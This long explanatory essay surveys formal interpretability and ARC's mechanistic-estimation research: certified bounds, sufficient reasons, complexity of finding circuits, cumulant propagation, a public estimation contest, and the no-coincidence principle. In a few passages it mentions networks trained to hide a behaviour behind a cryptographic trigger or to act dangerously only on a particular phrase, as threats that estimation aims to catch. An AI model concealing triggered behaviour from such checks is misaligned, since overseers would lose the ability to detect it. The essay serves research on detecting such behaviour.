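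Other researchers have settled for guarantees about inputs close to a given one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) allows words in a sentence to be swapped for synonyms and bounds how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can then differ from the part of the model it replaces. In GPT-2, the bounds were larger in later layers. A search for inputs that cause large errors also found larger errors there, so the increase wasn't only due to overly conservative bounds.

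Retraining an autoencoder with this test in mind cut the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features on the original sentence could be proven to stay in the top 20. This may not be a flaw in the autoencoder. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of single-word replacements, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's behavior does.

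Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because their tools can't follow a set of sentences through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies claims about attention, such as which words receive most of it, for a limited range of changes to one input. Neither method guarantees the model's behaviour over all its inputs.

### Sufficient reasons

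All of these proofs start from an explanation that somebody has already found. Theoretical work on how much computing it takes to find one has mainly dealt with a simpler kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, which concerns a single output and doesn't describe the mechanism. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the output, whatever values the other features take.

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a job and savings. Alice has all three. "Alice has a guarantor" is a sufficient reason for the approval, and so is "Alice has a job and savings". Both reasons are minimal, because dropping any part of either would leave too little to guarantee approval. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) calls a minimal sufficient reason a prime-implicant explanation. The guarantor is also the smallest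 sufficient reason, because it is one fact and the other reason needs two.

We can also ask for a set of features that makes the output likely instead of certain. If each unknown feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the program approves 62.5% of all applicants and 75% of those with a job. Alice's job alone is a probabilistic reason at any threshold up to 75%. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) calls such a set δ-relevant, where δ is the threshold.

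Minimal sufficient reasons are easy to find if we can easily check whether a set of features is sufficient. We start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time, keeping any that the set needs to stay sufficient. This works because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Probabilistic reasons lack this property, because learning another true fact about the input can make the program's actual output less likely. Suppose Bob has savings and a guarantor but no job, and the program approves his loan. If we know nothing about Bob, the chance of approval is 62.5%. Once we learn that he has no job, it falls to 50%.

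*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids the problem by instead limiting the chance that a random input both shares the chosen features and gets a different output. Adding features can only lower this chance. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, a fast algorithm can then find a minimal set. However, this guarantee is weaker. Fewer than one in a thousand random inputs share any given ten yes-or-no features, so any ten features pass a limit of 0.1%, even if they have nothing to do with the output.

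### How hard is the search?

Computer scientists group problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input. An algorithm counts as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. For a network with yes-or-no inputs, the classes we need are:

| Class | What makes a problem belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A fast algorithm solves it | What is the output on this input? |
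| NP | If the answer is yes, there is evidence we can check fast | Does any input give the output "approve"? |
| coNP | If the answer is no, there is evidence we can check fast | Is this set of features sufficient? |
| BPP | A fast algorithm that uses random choices is very likely to be right | Is the output "approve" for at least 90% of inputs, if we know the share is either that high or below 80%? |
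| PP | It comes down to whether more than half of the possibilities qualify | Is the output "approve" for more than half of all inputs? |

One approved applicant settles the NP example, and one exception settles the coNP example, but we may have to search every input to find either. A problem is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast algorithm solves any NP-complete problem.

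*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to compare types of model. Its criterion, as restated in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024), is that a model is interpretable if we can compute explanations of it efficiently. The 2020 paper proves that, if P ≠ NP, linear models and models based on decision trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks.

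A smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. We rank the features by how much flipping each one would change the total, then keep the highest-ranked ones until the rest can't change the answer. In a neural network, a feature's effect can depend on all the others, so no such ranking exists in general.

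This criterion concerns how much computation it takes to produce an explanation, not whether a person can follow it. A decision tree with a million branches would count as interpretable, although nobody could read it.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that deciding whether a given output has a probabilistic reason with at most k features is complete for a class called NP^PP. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if we had a machine that instantly answered any PP question. With such a machine, we could check whether a given set of features makes the output likely enough, but we would still have to find the right set, and 100 features can form about 17 trillion sets of ten.

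Wäldchen and colleagues considered an approximate version of the problem, in which we only have to distinguish sets that reach the threshold from sets that miss it by a clear margin. A few hundred random inputs are enough to tell 90% from 80%, so we no longer need the PP machine. This lowers the class to NP^BPP, but we still have to search over sets. They also proved that no fast algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set reasonably well.

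*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) concludes that finding the smallest probabilistic reasons exactly is unrealistic for classifiers in general. It reports useful practical results for simpler types of classifier, using sets that are minimal but not necessarily the smallest.

### Finding a circuit

Searching for a small circuit raises the same problem inside the network, where we choose components instead of input features. In 2025, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found many versions of this problem intractable, but they also found that we can reach a more modest goal, a "quasi-minimal" circuit, with very few checks. A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful.

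In a network of 1,000 components, we can find a circuit that works but breaks when we remove one particular component in about ten checks. We put the components in any order and remove the first 500. If the remaining circuit still works, we remove more, and if it doesn't, we put some back, halving the range each time. The search reaches such a circuit because the whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point in the order, removing the next component must break the circuit.

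Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how little this may tell us. In their example, a circuit takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has six parts. Part 1 computes x₂, parts 2 and 3 each compute x₁, parts 4 and 5 each compute x₁ XOR x₂, and part 6 always gives 0. The circuit combines all six with XOR, so it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, which leaves x₂. We can ask for a minimal circuit in four increasingly strict senses:

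- **Quasi-minimal:** removing some component breaks the circuit. All six parts together qualify, because we can't remove part 1.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component breaks it. Parts 1, 2 and 3 qualify, although we could remove 2 and 3 together.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components breaks it. Parts 2 and 4 qualify.
- **Smallest:** no other faithful circuit has fewer components. Only part 1 qualifies.

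If we start with all six parts and remove them one at a time, we can drop part 6 but then get stuck with parts 1 to 5, even though part 1 works alone. A larger circuit isn't always more faithful here, since adding part 2 to part 1 breaks it. Hadad and colleagues found a stricter test that avoids this problem. The circuit has to work for every value that the removed components could take over a suitable range of inputs, not just for one choice of replacement activations. Restoring a component then gives it one of the values already allowed for, so (under a technical condition) it can't break the circuit. With this test, removing components one at a time always leads to a subset-minimal circuit.

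To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues collect groups of components that we can't remove all at once without breaking the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so the smallest set of components that does this can't be larger than the smallest circuit. Finding that set is NP-complete, but modern software often does it quickly. In some runs, the circuit they had found was the same size as this set, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

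They tested circuits in small image classifiers, using software that can prove what a network does throughout a continuous range of inputs. For comparison, they also found circuits by the usual method of checking a sample of inputs, and then tested whether these matched the network on all slightly altered versions of the images:

| Images | Time with samples | Sampled circuits that always matched | Time with proofs | Average components, samples / proofs |
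|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 16.5 / 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 12.6 / 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 28.9 / 29.6 |
| Runways | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 5.8 / 6.8 |

Every circuit found with proofs matched the network's output, because the method required it, and these circuits were only slightly larger than those found without proofs. Finding them took thousands of times more computing, and the guarantee covers only small changes to particular images.

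Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits while letting the activations that replace the rest of the network vary. Circuits found using zeros or averages as the replacements stayed faithful in 33% to 63% of cases, while those found with proofs always stayed faithful. Finding a circuit with proofs took up to 90 minutes. The guarantee covers a whole range of replacements, which partly answers the complaint that a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

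### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness result means that no fast algorithm works for every possible network, assuming P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture. Theorists usually prove one by showing how to build a network that encodes a difficult puzzle, so that anyone who could explain the network could solve the puzzle. Training may never produce such a network. The software that Hadad and colleagues used shows that problems with no fast general solution can be manageable in the cases that arise in practice.

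The results also depend on the kind of explanation we ask for. Much of the difficulty comes from insisting on the smallest reason or circuit, and a minimal one, from which nothing can be removed, may be good enough. But finding a minimal one still requires a check at each step, and even that check can be hard for a neural network.

We can't assume that trained networks are easy to explain either. The errors that spoiled the proofs of Gross and colleagues arose in ordinary trained networks with a single layer. Someone could also depart from ordinary training to hide a behaviour, making it depend on a cryptographic puzzle, and a method that works on typical networks might then fail on the one that matters most.

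Finally, these results apply to someone who has only the finished network. ARC could give its 23-bit explanation of the circuit that always outputs TRUE because it had built the circuit by negating one half. Someone given only the gates would have had to discover that relationship. The hope of finding explanations during training depends on the same advantage, since whoever trains a network can watch its structure form.

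## Can an explanation predict behaviour more cheaply than running the network?

Since guaranteed bounds soon become useless in deep networks, ARC is willing to accept a good estimate instead. But sampling already gives estimates without any explanation. For this purpose, an explanation is worth having only if it gives a better estimate for the same amount of computing.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

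An example in *competing with sampling* shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a program classes a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and we know from the structure of the network and the program that the three are independent. We can then estimate each rate separately, using about a million samples for each, and multiply them to get the rate of catastrophes, 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. If we didn't know the conditions were independent, we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect even one catastrophe.

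Three million samples would give only a rough answer, because each condition would turn up about once. Estimating each rate to within about 10% would take 100 million samples per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

The estimate saves computation only because we know that the three conditions are independent. If a single cause produces all three, they occur together on one input in a million, and the estimate is a trillion times too low. An explanation that is wrong about correlations can therefore be worse here than no explanation.

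ARC hopes to train AI systems so that estimates of this kind are as low as possible. Nobody would have to read the explanation behind the estimate. ARC expects it to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and it could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to follow. Most interpretability researchers instead want a partial account that people can understand.

### What counts as mechanistic

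The example still samples each condition, which ARC would like to avoid. It wants mechanistic estimates in the sense described earlier, made without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

Such an estimate can be far off. Suppose we estimate from a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, but then try 100 of its million possible inputs and get 1 every time. The mechanistic estimate rises only to 0.0001, even if the network always outputs 1.

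ARC accepts this. It believes that in such a case there is a short explanation of why the output is always 1, and that the estimate should change only when someone provides that explanation.

The rule is less strict about the inputs. We can't deduce from a network's weights how often people ask it for homework help, so we have to look at real requests. ARC sees no danger in this because, although training may have shaped the network to produce misleading behaviour, nothing has shaped the world's data that way. For example, if we know that an input follows a bell curve but don't know its centre, we can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the network's average output for that curve.

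"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so even ARC's own work includes a borderline case. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) average a function, for some kinds of network, by evaluating it at 100 carefully chosen points. They concede that this is arguably not mechanistic and leave the question open.

### The matching sampling principle

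In 2025, ARC stated its goal as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It says that every network architecture has an estimation algorithm G, and that for any weights θ there is some advice π that lets G estimate the network's average output under four conditions:

- The advice is no longer than a constant times the length of the weights.
- For any tolerance ε, G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
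- The squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- The estimate is mechanistic.

In symbols, the first three are |π| ≤ O(|θ|), a running time of O(Time(Mθ)/ε²), and

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[Mθ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[Mθ(x)].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling, which is Var/N for the average of N random outputs and so ε² × Var when N = 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the outputs' standard deviation.

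ARC limits the length of the advice partly because it wants to update the advice during training about as fast as the weights. ARC also thinks longer advice should never be necessary, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for a network to have much more structure than its weights could describe.

The main argument for the principle is that a network's average shouldn't differ much from a simple estimate without a reason. For example, a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs might output 1 49% of the time when a simple estimate gives 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. If it arises because several gates share inputs, the advice can include this fact, and G can use it to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

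But perhaps only the first 10 inputs matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no particular reason. The advice then only has to identify the 90 inputs that don't matter, and G can try every combination of the other 10.

If G has time for only 512 of them, it should assume that half of the others give 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This modest improvement is why the principle requires G only to match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

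ARC considered a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimate can always do strictly better than sampling. As the number of samples grows, sampling's squared error shrinks like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the sum of these errors is infinite. The conjecture says there is always a mechanistic estimator for which the sum is finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is true for several problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, so the stronger conjecture is false in general. The original principle has not been proved or disproved.

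Suppose an explanation could predict a network's behaviour with less computation than running the network. Wu and colleagues point out that we could then estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

### Advice that states the answer

The version above has a loophole, because the advice could contain the network's average output and G could copy it. This would meet the limits on length, time and error without explaining anything, and only the undefined word "mechanistic" would rule it out.

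To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, a random context c. G now has to estimate the average output over x for whatever context it receives, and its error is averaged over contexts:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[Mθ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[Mθ(c, x)]]

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, each with its own average. Advice of the permitted length can't list all these averages, so it has to contain something that helps in most contexts, and a description of the network's structure is the obvious candidate. The repair helps less if the network's average barely depends on the context, because a single number would then work for every c.

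ARC can't ask for accuracy in every context. A context could encode a complicated program for the network to run, and the advice can't explain that program because the advice must be the same for all contexts.

G also has to use its advice without checking it. Suppose someone tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one whose average is furthest from 50%. No structure explains that average, so the advice can only be an unproven statement that the network is unlucky. ARC considered requiring advice that G can check, but this would multiply G's running time by the length of the weights, which is at least a billion for a network with a billion weights.

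### Cumulants

When the weights are random, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling. It is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022.

Cumulants describe how quantities vary, separately and together. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X. The second-order ones are the variance κ(X, X) and the covariance κ(X, Y). Higher orders cover whatever the lower ones leave out of the average of a product:

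E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

The two coins from the discussion of correlations show what the third order adds. Let X be 1 if the first coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, and let Y be the same for the second coin. Let Z be 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. All three means and all three covariances are 0, but XYZ is always 1. So κ(X, Y, Z) = 1, which captures the rule Z = XY that the pairwise correlations don't show.

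In a normal distribution (a bell curve), every cumulant above the second order is zero. If we track only means and covariances, we are therefore treating the activations as normal. This is another way of presuming independence, because we assume a higher-order cumulant is zero unless we have computed it.

For a network with normally distributed inputs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
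2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter the first layer of neurons.
3. Work out how ReLU changes them, using a formula that starts from a normal distribution and adds corrections for the higher cumulants.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and give the mean of the last layer as the estimate.

At no point does the network run on an input.

For example, a neuron might multiply two independent normal inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, by 0.6 and 0.8 and add the results. The sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, which raises the mean to 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. It also halves the average square to 0.5, so the new variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. Apart from rounding, this calculation is exact because a weighted sum of independent normal inputs is also normal.

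The calculation becomes approximate in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron multiplies the same two inputs by 0.8 and −0.6. The covariance of the two sums is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the neurons are independent. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If we treat it as normal, its mean after ReLU is √0.682 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true value is 0.282, so our estimate is 17% too high. The difference isn't normal, partly because both neurons output zero at once a quarter of the time.

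The error is much smaller when the layer is wide. If the neuron in the next layer added up 128 independent differences like this one, their sum would be very close to normal, and the error would be about 0.04%.

We can reduce the error further by tracking more cumulants, but their number grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has a table of 256² = 65,536 covariances (about half of them duplicates) and another of about 16.8 million third-order cumulants. ARC's faster version stores the larger tables as combinations of smaller ones.

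In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 that is about 0.06, while the variance of a single neuron is around 1. An approximation that is good enough for the covariances can be much too crude for the variances. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants more precisely when the same neuron appears in them more than once. When they left out this step and a related correction, their method's error stopped falling as the network got wider.

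### Wide random networks

The algorithm reads the weights of one particular network and makes an estimate for that network. Most theory about wide random networks instead describes the average over all the weights a network might have had, which doesn't help us predict how this network differs from the others.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. This holds on average over random weights, once the network is wide enough and ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

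The main experiment in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* used networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the right answers. Their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and the paper reports that they sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

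The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With two hidden layers, the faster versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times better than sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. With K = 3, doubling the network's depth could multiply the squared error by eight. Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. They think a better mechanistic algorithm could also avoid this growth, but they don't have one.

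These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When timed on the same hardware, the algorithm still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but it was often slower for deeper ones. Wu and colleagues explain that a small share of the operations, which they wrote in slow code, takes up most of the running time. The count also leaves out duplicate calculations that their program performs but a better one could skip. Neither problem looks fundamental, but for now the program is unlikely to save time on most networks.

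### Rare events

The result on rare events matters more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of passing. They then compared methods on networks where passing ranged from common to extremely rare.

Their algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 samples when it tracked third-order cumulants. That is too few samples to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 570,000 runs. About 99% of the time, we would never see the event and would estimate its probability as zero. The rest of the time, we would see it once and estimate a probability 100 times too high. The average squared error is larger than if we always guessed zero.

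For events as rare as one in 5,695, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30%. It continued to beat every alternative until the probability fell to about one in 50 million. For rarer events, no method was much better than guessing a probability of zero.

A fairly sensible alternative that takes little compute is to estimate the mean and variance of the neuron's input from the samples, then calculate how often a normal variable with that mean and variance would exceed 3. This beat guessing zero but did worse than cumulant propagation, mainly because it ignores the higher cumulants. Estimating the third-order cumulants from samples as well helped, though not as much as calculating them from the weights.

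This is good evidence that reasoning from weights is most useful where sampling is weakest. But it falls well short of the example with three conditions, where the probability was 10⁻¹⁸ and the method depended on knowing exactly how the event could happen. The rare event here was also only an extreme value of one neuron. A trained network might do something dangerous only in response to a particular phrase, and tracking how far the activations differ from a bell curve may not reveal that.

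### A public contest

Handling depth is hard enough that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked the public to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the contest, which runs on the platform AIcrowd and offered more than $150,000 in prizes in later rounds. Each entry is a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the last layer. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, or by a set minimum share if the program uses less. Entries may use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to do without it.

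The first main phase opened in June 2026 with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times deeper than in the warm-up round (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Sampling did better than cumulants at this depth. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, describes several methods much more sophisticated than running the network on random inputs. They used about 66,000 inputs spaced very evenly in opposite pairs. They also used the weights, for instance to skip neurons that are almost always inactive. In one team's tests, ordinary random inputs gave 2.36 times the error of inputs arranged this way.

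The same team built an improved version of cumulant propagation that cut the error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method. Its error was still about eight times that of running the same networks on evenly spaced inputs. So for deep, fairly narrow networks, the best published approach is to run the network while making some use of its weights.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and only 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and they did become more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a solo entry that used cumulant propagation and ranked about tenth in September 2026. It scored about 200 times better than pure sampling.

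| Method, as 504aldo developed it | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances only | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third-order cumulants added | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Rough fourth-order cumulants added | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Third-order cumulants alone cut the error by a factor of nearly 90. ARC's published method for calculating them would have used 3.7 times the permitted budget, so 504aldo found a way to compress the contributions from earlier layers. Claude, a language model, wrote all the code and notes under 504aldo's direction. These figures come from the public leaderboard, and the final ranking depends on a private test with new networks.

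Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth fits both outcomes. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, which lowers the conjectured limit on the squared error with third-order cumulants by a factor of 8³ = 512. The main experiment with four hidden layers of 256 neurons also had a ratio of 1/64. The organisers chose the new shape to suit cumulants, so the second phase shows that cumulants can win by a wide margin on networks of the right shape, but not that they are better in general.

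The contest also raised a new form of the question of what counts as mechanistic. 504aldo's program never samples the network it is estimating, but it contains constants fitted to eight other random networks. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, goes further and trains part of the estimator. Both methods rely on new networks resembling the ones used to fit them. That is safe in the contest, where all the networks come from the same random distribution, but not for a trained network that might differ from the others in exactly the way we are worried about. The Alignment Research Center says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants or on sampling.

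### From random weights to trained ones

A random network's weights have no learned structure, so ARC's algorithm needs no advice about them. Its success shows that we can sometimes deduce a network's behaviour with less computing than it takes to run the network. The result doesn't test whether an explanation of learned structure would help, which is the more ambitious part of the matching sampling principle.

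Wu and colleagues tried the algorithm on networks in training. They trained a narrow network to imitate a wider random one, of width 16, by adjusting the narrow network's weights to lower a cumulant-based estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with about the same computation per step. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights become less random. Another possible reason is that a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step, while the errors of random samples tend to cancel out over many steps.

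High-order cumulants are small enough to ignore in a wide random network, but training can make particular ones important. A network could learn a rule like the one about the two coins, which doesn't affect the means or covariances, and similar rules could involve dozens of neurons. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so the advice would have to specify which ones matter.

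By the end of 2025, ARC had made some progress on a simple trained case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the weights after that layer. The approach has two parts:

1. Approximate the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in its inputs, and give the estimation algorithm the polynomial's coefficients as advice. They fit within the permitted length as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons.
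2. Calculate the cumulants of the polynomial's value from these coefficients, which requires adding up infinitely many terms. The average output follows from the cumulants.

The second part is the obstacle. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For more moderate widths, ARC needed a way to recognise which terms are too small to matter, and was still working on one.

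For deeper networks, there is only a plan so far. The advice would describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights, so that the algorithm could treat them as a typical result of that process, much as it now treats random weights. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated. A network could start by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to its own weights, and its behaviour could depend on the result. A short description of the weights might then not help, because the algorithm would need a short description of the function's output. ARC has not been able to derive an estimate of this kind that is needed even for the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*.

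## Can an explanation be found as cheaply as the network was trained?

According to the matching sampling principle, useful advice exists for every network, but the principle doesn't provide a way to find it. If finding the advice took a thousand times as much computing as training the network, nobody would do it. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network, using a similar amount of computing. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies this step as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to expect it to work.

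### Searching for both at once

Finding an explanation might take no more compute than training the network did. With a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores candidates, we could search for a high-scoring explanation much as we search for good weights in training. The simplest hope is that explanations are no longer than the networks they explain. If so, an explanation of one behaviour of GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion parameters, would need at most that many parameters.

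If we could describe a network in 20 bits, we could find it by trying all 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities, and finding a 20-bit explanation would take no more tries. Real training improves the weights in small steps, so the argument has to hold at each step. If we have a good explanation of the current network and then change the weights slightly, we should be able to repair the explanation with an equally small or smaller change. ARC thinks an argument that works for random small changes would very plausibly extend to gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates small changes that will help.

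Some explanations are longer than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of a correlation between two sensors might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. Testing every such pattern would take about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) times as many tries as testing every 200-bit set of rules.

ARC repairs the conjecture by counting the computing that the network itself uses. A pattern can produce a strong correlation only if it appears often, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the network does should come across the pattern too. At the earlier rate of about 7 gliders per million random blocks of nine cells, the search would find one after about 150,000 blocks on average, and a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains almost a million blocks. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computing than finding the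 network and running it.

This deals with the 250 cells, but the search must also recognise that a glider matters, which is harder than coming across one. The grid contains countless patterns that have nothing to do with the sensors, so the score has to improve when the search picks out the right one. The circuit that always outputs TRUE showed how little guidance a step-by-step search may get. ARC admits that its argument skips many complexities, and claims only that the conjecture looks plausible and that nobody had found a clear counterexample.

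ARC also argues that other researchers need to solve the same search problem. If one neuron in a video predictor represents whether a person is standing in front of the camera, anyone who wants to understand the network has to find that neuron, and finding it is the hard part of explaining why the network predicts faces. ARC's task is easier in one respect, because people don't have to understand the explanation it finds. If even this search is infeasible, most ambitious forms of interpretability probably are too.

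### Outrageous coincidences

A search for an explanation can succeed only if one exists. ARC's reason for expecting explanations to exist comes from mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians are so confident that π is normal, meaning that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. People had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without seeing a pattern, but nobody had proved even that digits other than 0 and 1 keep appearing forever.

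Gowers argues that if some digit were too common, there would have to be a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would already show up in the first million digits. The first claim relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, it happens for a reason.

The second step is less secure. For example, e^(π√163) has twelve 9s immediately after the decimal point, followed by 25, so anyone who stopped at the 9s would take it for a whole number. The near miss also has a reason, because a formula expresses the number as the sum of 640,320³ + 744 and some extremely small terms.

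Minor coincidences can happen for no reason. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, points out that about a thousand statements take 10 bits to specify. If each had a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by luck. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than this. Gowers limits it to "natural" statements, which is partly a matter of taste, and ARC hopes to use the length of the statement instead. The philosophy paper *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* argues that two mathematical facts can depend on the same thing and still have no common explanation. This is compatible with Hilton's version of the principle, which allows for some coincidences.

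ARC also needs the reasons to be short. Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025, says ARC believes that an explanation, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement it explains. The Hadamard conjecture is hard to reconcile with this belief. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true.

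*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that mathematicians' success at reasoning their way to conclusions is very strange, given what complexity theory has proved about how hard deduction is. This objection casts more doubt on whether reasons can be found than on whether they exist.

### A conjecture about circuits

In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the informal principle into a mathematical conjecture so that it could be disproved. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which the output determines the input. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

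When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand to do so. The chance that none would is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have this property, for obvious reasons. If a circuit flips every bit, for example, the final zeros all become ones. The conjecture says that every circuit with the property has a structure we can point out. More exactly, it says that there is a fast algorithm V, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice π, such that:

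- For every circuit with the property, some π makes V accept, and its length is at most some fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

The second condition stops V from accepting everything, but it still lets V make mistakes. Suppose a 30-bit circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 inputs to the scrambled part end in ten zeros, so there is about a 37% chance that none of them gives an output ending in ten zeros. Once V has advice identifying the untouched bits, the property is no longer surprising, and V should accept. V will then wrongly accept roughly 63% of these circuits, so the advice is a heuristic explanation rather than a proof.

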